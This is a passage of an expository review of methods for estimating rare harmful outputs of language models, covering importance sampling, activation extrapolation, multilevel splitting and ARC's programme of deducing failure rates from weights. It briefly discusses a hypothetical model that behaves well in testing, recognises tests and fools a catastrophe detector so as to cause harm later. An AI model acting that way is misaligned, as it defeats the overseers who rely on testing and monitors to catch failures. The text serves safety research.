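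Even a perfect estimate of $Q(x)$ covers only one prompt. Importance sampling reduces the error from sampling too few replies, but not the variance of $\mathrm{Var}(Q)/m$ from testing only $m$ prompts. It would not help with the patchy model, where every risk is 0 or 1. Wu and Hilton apply the same reweighting to prompts instead of replies, to look for inputs on which a model fails.

Most outside evaluators can't use an altered copy because the leading companies don't release their weights. A company could run the method itself, or let a body such as UK AISI run it. Angell and colleagues suggest that a future version might need only token probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's reply. Liu and colleagues' method can run without activations if the judge scores the unfinished replies, but its estimates were then less accurate, with errors of 32% to 61% on the three categories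 of harmful request.

Longer outputs are the harder obstacle. Angell and colleagues give formulas for models that reason before answering and for conversations with several turns, but they tested only single replies from models that don't reason first. The agents that UK AISI tested ran for up to 200 turns. If an altered copy wrote all of those turns, the run's importance weight would be a product of many thousands of probability ratios. Switching back to the original model after a few tokens keeps the weights manageable, but it helps only if the opening of a run strongly affects whether the agent fails much later.

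## Estimating rare outputs of small transformers

When a few rare prompts cause all the failures, as in the patchy model, the evaluator has to either make those prompts more common or infer how often they occur without finding any. Wu and Hilton compared both approaches on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They used transformers small enough that they could check the estimates by brute force.

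### A harmless token as the failure

Before a language model outputs a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Under greedy decoding, the token with the highest logit becomes the output. Wu and Hilton pick a target token $t$ at random and count a prompt as a failure if $t$ is the model's next token. With $M_i(x)$ as the logit of token $i$ on prompt $x$, the failure rate is

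$$R=P_{x\sim D}\big[M_t(x)>M_i(x)\ \text{for every } i\neq t\big].$$

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the token "tree" as an example of a target. This harmless token stands in for the verdict of a catastrophe detector, which the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes as a program that can tell whether a model's proposed action would cause large-scale harm. Both outcomes are binary, and the estimation methods would work the same way for a dangerous token.

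Checking for a harmless token such as "tree" also takes no judgement, so the judge makes no mistakes. Hundreds of such targets have known rates, whereas nobody has a collection of real failures known to occur once in a billion prompts.

The prompts come from eight classes, each defined by the probability of every token at every position. Most positions are drawn independently. One class contains English words at their usual frequencies, in no meaningful order. Others contain hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, Spanish text, or "He screamed:" followed by capital letters. The prompts are 21 to 34 tokens long.

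Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, trained on web text and Python code. They used the 4.3 billion runs that gave their reference values to choose target tokens, usually 256 per model and class, all with rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method had a budget of about $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs per target. With that budget, naive sampling has a 48% chance of producing a token with a rate of $10^{-5}$ at least once, and a 0.7% chance for a rate of $10^{-7}$.

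### Searching for the rare prompts

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw prompts from a distribution $q$ that makes the target output more common, then weight each success by $D(x)/q(x)$.

The first method chooses $q$ with gradients. A gradient estimates how much the target's logit would rise if one token in the prompt were swapped for another. Averaging the gradients over a batch of prompts gives a score $s_i(x_i)$ for each possible token at position $i$, and the method then sets

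$$q_i(x_i)\propto D_i(x_i)\,e^{s_i(x_i)/T}.$$

The constant $T$ controls the strength of the change. Suppose a token has a 1% probability at some position and its score is 3 higher than every other token's. With $T=1$, its probability rises to 17%, and with $T=0.3$ it rises above 99%. The method draws a new batch from $q$, recalculates the scores and repeats this 256 times. The final estimate is the average over all the batches.

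This $q$ still treats the positions as independent, so it can miss combinations. If a model outputs "tree" only when the last two tokens of the prompt match, no token in either position helps by itself. The second method therefore scores the whole prompt:

$$q(x)\propto D(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}.$$

There are too many prompts to calculate this distribution directly, so the method samples from it with a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current prompt. Each step picks a random position in the prompt, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by the standard Metropolis–Hastings rule. In the long run, this rule makes the walk visit each prompt in proportion to $q$. The method discards the first third of the walk because the early prompts still depend on where it started. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from a technique for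 finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training.

Both methods return zero unless they find at least one prompt that produces the target. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any text into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a text that gives a chosen result, so these methods have no realistic chance of finding one. But treating the bits as random gives a sensible estimate of $2^{-256}$ for the probability of any particular result.

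### Turning n samples into n²

The other family of methods, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary prompts, fits a distribution to the activations or logits, and calculates how often the target would have the highest logit under that distribution, so it doesn't need to find a failure.

The simplest version fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. According to Hilton, when the team modelled the logits as normal, the curve matched the bulk of the data but not the tails, which matter for rare outputs. They found the normal model most useful for splitting the activations into two pieces, and they built a better method from that split.

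Quadratic logit decomposition starts with the final activations from $n$ prompts, each a list of 512 numbers. It first rescales and rotates these lists so that the coordinates all have the same variance and no two are correlated, a step called whitening. Next it chooses one direction in the whitened space and splits each list into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$. It then assumes that $a$ and $b$ are independent, so that any $a$ could have occurred with any $b$. If $S$ is the set of activations for which the target has the highest logit, the estimate is

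$$\hat R=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\big\{(i,j): a_i+b_j\in S\big\}.$$

Suppose, for example, that the two parts $a$ and $b$ are single numbers, and the target comes first when they add up to at least 10. Three prompts give the pairs (6, 1), (2, 5) and (3, 2). Their sums are 7, 7 and 5, so the target never comes first. But the three values of $a$ and three values of $b$ make nine combinations, and only one of them, 6 with 5, adds up to at least 10, so the estimate is one in nine.

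With 65,536 prompts there are 4.3 billion combinations, the same as the number of prompts used to compute the reference values. The method doesn't have to check each combination, because for any given $b$, the values of $a$ that put the target first form a single interval. A computer can sort the values of $a$ once and then quickly count how many fall within each interval.

The benefit depends on how evenly the two parts contribute. For normally distributed parts and a rate of $10^{-8}$, Wu and Hilton's formulas give about 10,000 prompts if $a$ and $b$ matter equally and 28,000 if $b$ matters twice as much. If only $a$ matters, recombining doesn't help, and the method needs 100 million prompts, the same as naive sampling. Because $b$ has 511 dimensions and $a$ has only one, they looked for an especially influential direction for $a$. They chose the direction of the shortest whitened vector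 for which the target comes first.

Independence is a stronger assumption than the absence of correlation. In the small example, prompts that make $a$ as high as 6 may never make $b$ as high as 5, and then the true rate could be zero. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) describes activation extrapolation as a hybrid of sampling and deductive estimation, which derives estimates from a network's structure instead of generalising from examples. The hybrid can assign a probability to an event that never appeared in the sample, but only by assuming something about how the activations combine.

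### The first ranking

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate $\hat R$ with the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$L(R,\hat R)=\frac{R}{\hat R}-\ln\frac{R}{\hat R}-1.$$

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0, an estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The loss depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability, so a tenfold error in the same direction gives the same loss at $10^{-9}$ as at $10^{-5}$. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, so evaluators minimize their expected loss by reporting their honest best estimate.

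An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the methods returned many zeros, so Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate $\hat R$ with $a\hat R^{\,c}+b$, which turns every zero into $b$. They chose the constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ for each method and prompt class to minimise the loss on the other target tokens. Naive sampling would return almost all zeros, so they used the best constant guess to represent it.

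The table gives the average loss over the eight classes. The last column gives the typical factor by which the estimates were wrong, calculated from a second measure in the same experiment, the squared error of the logarithm.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14 times |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12 times |
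| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9 times |
| Importance sampling, gradients | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7 times |
| Importance sampling, Markov chain | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5 times |

Importance sampling performed best. Both families of methods beat naive sampling, though the normal curve method barely did. One of the two importance sampling methods had the lowest loss in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and prompt class. The gradient method did worse on larger models, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models depending more on interactions between tokens.

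When they gave quadratic logit decomposition far more samples, it improved but levelled off before matching importance sampling. More samples should eventually make up for an uneven split between $a$ and $b$, so they attribute the remaining gap to the assumption that $a$ and $b$ are independent.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to either family. Quadratic logit decomposition uses the same 65,536 runs for all 256 targets, while importance sampling uses new runs for each target, almost 17 million in total. The Alignment Research Center says that more advanced sampling methods might have done better than the two it tried. It didn't test them because it was more interested in activation extrapolation.

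The result also does not clearly favor black-box methods. Hilton calls importance sampling a black-box method but admits that the label is somewhat arbitrary, because both versions of it use gradients. An evaluator would need the model's weights to calculate them.

### A score that allows zeros

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ come from the true rates. Real evaluators don't have those, and if they did, they wouldn't need an estimate. Their replacement, the shifted-power Bregman loss, scores the raw estimates:

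$$L(R,\hat R)=R^{\alpha-2}\int_R^{\hat R}\frac{t-R}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The integral adds up a penalty over all the rates between the true one and the estimate. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the total finite when the estimate is zero, and the factor $R^{\alpha-2}$ makes the penalty for a tenfold error about the same at every rate. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. At $\alpha=1.5$ the two penalties are nearly equal, about 3.0 for a tenfold error. Higher values penalise underestimates more, and $\alpha=2$ with $\varepsilon=0$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

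With the $\varepsilon$ that Parulekar and Liu use at $\alpha=1.5$, estimating zero for a true rate of $10^{-7}$ still gives a loss of about 330, over 100 times the loss for a tenfold error. The loss for a zero estimate depends heavily on $\varepsilon$, so the score of any method that often returns zero does too.

### A rare event in eight steps

Parulekar and Liu also test a new estimator based on multilevel splitting, an established simulation technique that breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of $10^{-8}$ can be reached in eight steps that each have a probability of 0.1. They score each list of activations by the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target comes first when the score is above zero. If $L_1,\dots,L_K$ are rising thresholds that end at zero, then

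$$R=P(s\ge L_1)\times P(s\ge L_2\mid s\ge L_1)\times\cdots\times P(s\ge L_K\mid s\ge L_{K-1}).$$

With steps of 0.1 and 2,000 lists of activations, the procedure would be:

1. Find the score that 10% of the lists exceed, and make it the first threshold.
2. Discard the 1,800 lists below the threshold and copy the other 200 until there are 2,000 again.
3. Change each copy slightly many times, rejecting any change that takes it below the threshold, so that the copies spread out.
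4. Find the score that 10% of the new lists exceed, and repeat until the threshold reaches zero.

Eight rounds give an estimate of $0.1^8=10^{-8}$. If the 2,000 lists in each round were independent, the estimate's relative error would be about 19%. Naive sampling would need almost 3 billion draws to reach the same error. In practice, Parulekar and Liu keep the top 40% of lists in each round, so a rate of $10^{-8}$ takes about 20 rounds, and each round attempts 900 changes to every list.

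Without some limit, these changes would soon produce activations unlike any the model computes from real prompts. Parulekar and Liu therefore fit a Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal curve, to the activations from 65,536 ordinary prompts. They accept or reject each change based on how plausible the resulting activations are under this distribution.

### When underestimates cost more

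Parulekar and Liu compared their estimator with three of the earlier methods on the same models and prompt classes. They first corrected an error in the public code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved that method's results. The table gives average losses without any adjustment based on the true rates.

| Method | $\alpha=1.5$: 1, 2 and 4 layers | $\alpha=2$: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
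| Importance sampling, Markov chain | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, gradients | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |

Importance sampling drops from first place to last because it often finds no successful prompt and returns zero. When the loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, multilevel splitting does best on the one-layer and four-layer models and is nearly tied on the two-layer model, where the hexadecimal prompts account for two thirds of its loss. When the loss penalizes underestimates more, quadratic logit decomposition does best on all three models because it tends to overestimate.

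A developer who wants to rule out a catastrophe would probably rather overestimate its probability, and Parulekar and Liu suggest values of $\alpha$ from 3 to 6 for that purpose. But a good score on such a scale can reflect caution more than accuracy. Estimating $10^{-7}$ for every token would have beaten all four methods at $\alpha=1.5$. Every true rate is within a factor of 100 of that estimate, so the penalty on any token would be at most 16.2. At $\alpha=2$, the penalty for always estimating $10^{-5}$ would be at most 8.2 per token, far below every method's average on the two larger models.

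A constant answer depends on knowing the range of rates in the test, and it can't show which tokens are more likely than others. Wu and Hilton's adjustment gave the methods similar help, and the adjusted methods beat the best constant answer. The estimates therefore contain information about the true rates, but the unadjusted estimates are often wrong by orders of magnitude.

Repeating the estimate doesn't reveal these errors. Parulekar and Liu ran multilevel splitting five times on each of 264 targets, and the five results usually agreed to within about 25%. But the errors varied across tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and prompt class. An evaluator who saw five matching results could easily mistake a badly biased estimate for an accurate one.

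Multilevel splitting has its greatest advantage on the rarest tokens, whose reference values are also the least certain. A token with a rate of $10^{-9}$ appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference value has a standard error of 48%. Among tokens with rates above about one in two million, quadratic logit decomposition did better on the two-layer and four-layer models, even at $\alpha=1.5$.

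Multilevel splitting also takes much more computation. It was 3 to 7 times slower per token than importance sampling and 300 to 400 times slower than quadratic logit decomposition. On the two-layer model, one estimate took over 100 times as much arithmetic as running the model on 65,536 prompts. At that rate, estimates for 256 tokens take around half as much computation as the brute-force calculation that gave the reference values. Multilevel splitting should compare better on a large model, because it repeats only the last step of the network.

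### Bias from the fitted distribution

Multilevel splitting estimates how often the target ranks first when activations are drawn from the fitted distribution. This frequency can differ from the frequency on real prompts, and running the method for longer doesn't correct the difference.

Parulekar and Liu tested how much the choice of distribution matters on the two-layer model, using 12 tokens from each of three prompt classes. For the hexadecimal prompts, a normal distribution made 11 of the 12 estimates at least 1,000 times too low. A t-distribution with their usual tails made one estimate that low, and a t-distribution with even heavier tails made none that low. The choice made little difference for the English or Python prompts.

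Like the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, the result depends on an assumed distribution, but of activations rather than risks. Parulekar and Liu chose the distribution using tokens with rates between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, which ordinary sampling can measure. They therefore did not need to know the rates of tokens thousands of times rarer in advance, but they had to assume that the same distribution works for them.

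The usual version also treats the whitened coordinates as independent, so it still partly relies on the assumption behind quadratic logit decomposition. A version that let several coordinates be extreme together corrected the one remaining bad estimate for hexadecimal prompts. Some of the activations may not correspond to any prompt, which could also bias the estimates, because both activation methods would count those activations if the target ranked first.

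### From one token to a harmful reply

The failures that matter usually take many tokens, and an agent may also run programs and react to the results. If a single token were dangerous, a developer could block it. Hilton agrees that a practical method would have to handle long outputs and agents' interactions with programs, and calls the prospect "scarily ambitious". Random sampling of tokens is less of a problem in principle, because one can treat the random numbers as part of the input.

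A learned judge could turn a long reply back into a single-token event. Wu and Hilton suggest defining "writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, shown the code and asked whether it contains bugs, ends its answer with "YES". Nobody has tried these methods on such an event. The gradient would have to pass through the judge and the model, but it can't pass directly through the discrete choice of each token. A method based on activations would need the judge's activations, and its estimate would include the judge's mistakes.

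Importance sampling is harder to use with realistic prompts than the activation methods are. Computing the importance weights requires the exact probability of each prompt, which nobody knows for the messages users send. Wu and Hilton propose generating the prompts with a separate language model, which could supply those probabilities. The activation methods need only a sample of prompts, but activations from meaningful text may be harder to model than those from words drawn independently.

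The largest model in either study had four layers, but Wu notes that modern transformers can have over a hundred. In the original experiment, quadratic logit decomposition had a loss 32% lower than the best constant guess on the one-layer model, but only 18% lower on the four-layer model. Importance sampling with a Markov chain improved from 38% lower to 44% lower. Three small models are too few to show whether either trend continues in deeper models.

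## The case for deducing the rate from the weights

Methods that extrapolate from activations can estimate the rate of a failure that no sampled prompt has caused, but they still assume that the sampled activations are typical of the rest. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to avoid that assumption by deducing the failure rate from the network's weights, much as an engineer can calculate a bridge's maximum load without driving trucks over it until it collapses.

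### Training against an estimate

The purpose, as ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains, is to train a model out of failures that nobody has found. If the catastrophe detector $C$ returns 1 for a catastrophic output of the model $M$ and 0 for any other, the failure rate on a prompt class $D$ is

$$R=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))\big].$$

The developer would search for a class on which $R$ is high, train the model to bring $R$ down, and repeat. Ordinary adversarial training does this with individual prompts, so it makes no progress until somebody finds a prompt that causes a failure. Training could start without such a prompt if the developer had an estimate of $R$ deduced from the weights. Running the detector on every output after release may not be practical, because a reliable detector might consist of several models that investigate each action at length.

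ARC is especially worried about a model that behaves well in testing so that it can cause harm later. Such a model might mistake a test for a real opportunity once in a trillion prompts, too rarely for any practical number of trials to reveal. But ARC argues that a harmless model would act catastrophically far less often than that, because catastrophic actions are too complex to happen by accident. An estimate from the weights could therefore be wrong by a large factor and still distinguish the two models.

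A model cleverer than the detector could fool it. ARC's proposed remedy, mechanistic anomaly detection, would flag outputs that look harmless for an unusual reason. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Without mechanistic anomaly detection, even a perfect estimate of $R$ covers only the harm that the detector recognises.

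### Deduction and induction

Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. Each holds on one prompt in a million, and the structure of the model, the detector and the prompt class shows that they are independent. Then

$$R=(10^{-6})^3=10^{-18}.$$

Naive sampling would need about $10^{18}$ trials to produce a single failure. ARC says the structural estimate would need about 3 million, a million for each condition. That is optimistic, because about 75% of the time at least one condition would never occur in its million trials and the estimate would be zero. With 100 million trials per condition, the relative error falls to about 17%, and naive sampling would need roughly 100 billion times as many trials to match it.

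The calculation depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, $R$ would be $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher. Trials cannot establish independence at such low rates, as Butler and Finelli argued, but in ARC's example the structure provides evidence for it.

ARC calls an estimator mechanistic if it deduces its answer from a network's structure and never assumes that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has. Another of its examples shows how strict this is. Take a network that turns $n$ bits into a number, and suppose that a simple calculation from the weights suggests an average output of 0 and reveals nothing else. An evaluator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would return

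$$\frac{100}{2^n},$$

because it has found 100 outputs of 1 and has no structural reason to change its estimate for the others. For $n=20$, the answer is about 0.0001.

Sampling looks like the better method here. If a network can only output 0 or 1 and returns 1 on 100 randomly drawn inputs, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it returns 1 on at least 97% of all inputs. ARC accepts that random samples are usually representative, but objects that sampling shows only that there is some reason for the 1s, not what the reason is. ARC believes that whenever a network always returns 1, there is a short explanation for it, and a mechanistic estimator given that explanation would also return 1. Caution about the sampled result is easier to defend when the tested inputs might not represent the others, for example because a model can recognise a test.

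Deduction is more accurate than sampling when its assumptions are right. ARC illustrates this with the task of estimating the average score of the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Averaging the scores of 1,000 random numbers typically gives an error of about 0.03. Someone who presumes that the two scores are equally common, and that one number's score gives no information about another's, would divide the same total by $2^{30}$ instead of 1,000, which gives an answer very close to zero. If the presumption is right, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, so this answer is around 1,000 times more accurate. Mathematicians have proved that the two scores are equally common in the long run, but not that they are independent.

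A mechanistic estimator may choose at random which numbers to check, as long as it doesn't assume that the rest are like them.

### The presumption of independence

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu propose treating quantities as independent until someone gives an argument that they are not. Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about statements they can't prove. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites Erdős and Ulam, who gave a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem in 1971, and Terence Tao, who used the presumption in 2012 to argue for the ABC conjecture in number theory.

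A small circuit shows how the presumption works and how an argument can overturn it. The circuit takes three random bits and outputs 1 if

$$(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) \text{ and } (x_2 \text{ and } x_3).$$

Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so assuming they are independent gives a 1/16 probability that the output is 1. But $x_2$ appears in both brackets. The output is 1 whenever all three bits are 1, so accounting for the shared bit doubles the estimate to 1/8.

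The same reasoning works when an exact answer is too hard to compute. The Alignment Research Center considers logical formulas made of many clauses, where a random setting of the variables satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. For $k$ clauses, the first estimate of the chance of satisfying them all is $(7/8)^k$. Suppose that one variable appears in 20 of the clauses, and that setting it to "true" satisfies all 20. A random setting makes that variable true half the time, so the estimate rises about sevenfold. Finding more structure would change the estimate again.

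So it matters which arguments the estimator accepts. Someone who mentioned only the correlations that lower a failure rate could make a dangerous model look safe. Christiano and colleagues' main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the intuitively valid arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC began to judge its methods by whether they could keep up with sampling. The matching sampling principle, which Hilton presents as a conjecture, holds that they always can. Write $M_\theta$ for a network with architecture $M$ and weights $\theta$, with the catastrophe detector counted as part of the network. Its input consists of a context $c$ and a remainder $x$, both made of random bits. A generative model inside the network could turn those bits into realistic prompts. In full, the principle is:

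1. For every architecture $M$, there is an estimator $G_M$ such that,
2. for all weights $\theta$, there is an explanation $\pi$, no longer than a constant multiple of the length of $\theta$, such that,
3. for every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, the estimator is mechanistic, runs in time $O\big(\text{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2\big)$, and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

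The explanation describes the network's structure in some formal language. The estimator has to match $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its average squared error must be no larger than that of 10,000 random samples.

ARC added the context because, in a first version without one, the explanation could contain just the network's average output, which the estimator would copy. A context of 100 bits gives about $10^{30}$ different averages, far too many to list in an explanation of the permitted length. The bound applies to the average over random contexts because some contexts might encode arbitrary computer programs, and no explanation written in advance could cover every program.

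ARC believes the principle because anything that sampling can detect ought to have a cause in the network. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple calculation predicts 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. The cause may be that parts of the circuit share inputs, which the explanation can include. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for that figure, so the explanation only identifies the 10 bits. The estimator then gets the exact answer by running all 1,024 combinations, which is about a tenth of the runs that sampling needs.

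If there were time for only 512 runs, the estimator would treat the untested combinations as evenly split. Its typical error would be 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. Deduction gains little when much of the answer depends on unstructured detail, which is why ARC aims only to match sampling in the general case.

For rare failures, matching naive sampling is not enough. That standard allows an estimator with the time for $n$ runs a typical error of about $\sqrt{R/n}$, where $R$ is the small failure rate. If $R=10^{-6}$ and $n=10{,}000$, the allowed error is $10^{-5}$, ten times the rate itself. An estimator that always answered zero would meet the standard for any $n$ up to about $1/R$.

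The safety benefit therefore depends on ARC's further hope that an estimator able to match sampling on all weights would do far better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit. So far, the method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) has outperformed sampling on simple networks with random weights.

### Building the explanation during training

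The principle asserts only that an explanation exists. A second version, which ARC calls "train and explain", also requires a way to find it. Let $T$ be a training algorithm that turns a string of random bits $s$ into weights. The bits determine the starting weights and the random choice of training data at each step. For every such $T$ there must be an explaining algorithm $A$, which turns the same bits into an explanation and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error bound becomes an average over training runs as well as contexts:

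$$\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\Big[\big(G_M(T(s),A(s),c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_{T(s)}(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_{T(s)}(c,x)]\big].$$

The explaining algorithm would run alongside training and extend the explanation as the weights changed. If it took as long as training, the developer would need twice as much computation, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

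This may be feasible because training found the structure in a practical amount of time, so a process that follows training step by step might be able to record it. Recovering the structure from the finished weights could be much harder, especially if someone has deliberately scrambled them.

The estimator doesn't have to verify the explanation. Suppose training tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose failure rate is unusually high by luck. An explaining algorithm that followed the search could record this fact but could not give a short proof of it. ARC considers proof unnecessary here because the principle already requires accuracy on average over training runs. If the estimator did have to verify the explanation, ARC would multiply the permitted running time by the size of the weights, a factor of billions or more for a large model. ARC doesn't expect that much computation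 to be practical.

### Why a network should have an explanation

ARC's confidence that explanations exist comes from a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* recounts his view that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Mathematicians expect all ten digits to occur equally often in the decimal expansion of pi, though nobody has proved it. If 11% of the first million digits were 3s, the excess would be about 33 standard errors, and they would look for a cause.

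ARC made a formal conjecture out of this using reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Take a circuit with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have a probability of $2^{-n}$ of producing an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. The chance that none of them does is about

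$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n},$$

which for $n=10$ is about $10^{-445}$. Some circuits have this property anyway. One that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, for instance, and that is a complete explanation.

ARC conjectures that a fast checking algorithm could accept a short explanation for every circuit with the property, while accepting no explanation for 99% of random circuits. "Fast" and "short" mean that the algorithm's running time and the explanation's length grow no faster than some power of the circuit's size. Replacing 99% with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given an extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger forms. ARC suspects that the original conjecture is unprovable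 even if true. If it turned out to be false, ARC might lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction.

A trained network predicts text far better than a network with random weights, and ARC thinks a surprise like this must have a reason, though smaller surprises may not. Hilton gives the example of possibilities that take 10 bits to specify and each have a 1% chance of being true. There are about 1,000 of these, so around 10 should be true for no reason. Likewise, a network might fail on one prompt in a billion because of a meaningless quirk, and the no-coincidence principle gives no grounds for expecting an explanation. The principle fits deliberate failures better, since they require organised computation.

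### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's answers

David Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025, wrote three posts about the obstacles he saw in its programme, and ARC recommends them to its readers. He gave the full programme almost no chance of success and reported that his former colleagues usually put the chance at 10–20%.

He doubts the no-coincidence principle itself. According to the Hadamard conjecture, for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, whose rows are all perpendicular to one another. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it. ARC must therefore hold that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation nobody has found.

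Matolcsi's other objections concern what an explanation is. He recalls that when he described the work to outsiders, they soon asked what kind of object a heuristic argument was and what it meant to explain a behaviour, and he couldn't answer. The matching sampling principle partly answers these questions. Under this principle, an explanation is a string of limited length, and it is good enough if an estimator can use it to match sampling on random contexts.

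But the principle also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", and ARC has no formal definition of that word. Without that requirement the principle is trivially true, because naive sampling meets both the time bound and the error bound. ARC replies that its researchers have clear enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their work. This reply is reasonable for judging a particular estimator, since anyone can compare its speed and accuracy with those of sampling, but less satisfactory for a claim about every possible architecture.

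Some facts also have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, which it did because of American politics. Matolcsi asked where evaluators should stop accepting such brute facts. An explanation that accepts "the model behaves well when asked" as a brute fact is useless for safety.

ARC would now learn facts about the data from samples, then deduce what the network does with that data. It treats the two differently because training might produce a network that fools an evaluator, whereas nothing has optimised the outside world to do so. This answers the objection in principle, but ARC has spent little time on the details, and realistic prompts raise further problems.

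Matolcsi also worried that an explaining algorithm would waste computation. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two, and an algorithm that tried to derive both from gravity might run far longer than the training did. Under ARC's current plan, a single explanation covers whatever structure training put into the network, and the estimator uses its own running time for the unstructured details. The algorithm no longer has to select which behaviours to explain, but it still has to find the structure.

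### Finding an explanation and trusting it

Later work has not shown how to find that structure. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already identified finding it as the most likely technical obstacle, because ARC had no simple explanation of why the search should be feasible. "Train and explain" defines what an explaining algorithm must achieve but doesn't provide one.

ARC's best guess is that an explanation should be a compressed description of the network. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned without human games to copy, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights. That description is very short, but getting the weights from it means repeating the training. ARC suggests that a useful explanation might add longer descriptions that take progressively less time to run. In the same overview, ARC calls these thoughts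 half-baked and says it doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial case. Matolcsi raises the practical difficulty that a company that only fine-tunes an older model can no longer observe its early training, and might have to start from scratch.

Even with an explanation, a deduced estimate lacks the guarantee that Hoeffding's inequality gives a sampled one. The Alignment Research Center gives an example where its own earlier method, which models one layer at a time, fails. The first layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function $h(x)$ and passes on both $x$ and the answer. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the answers match, which they always do. A method that doesn't track how the first answer was computed treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates 50%. Ten samples would reveal that mistake, but wrongly treating three conditions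 for a catastrophe as independent could make the estimate a trillion times too low, and no practical number of samples would reveal the error.

No fast method is likely to be accurate on every network, so ARC looks for a weaker standard. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) suggests that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For instance, an estimator with a known tendency to underestimate would have to correct for it. This standard rules out predictable errors, but not errors caused by connections that nobody has noticed. ARC argues that whenever a heuristic estimate is badly wrong, a better argument exists that would correct it, but someone still has to find that argument.

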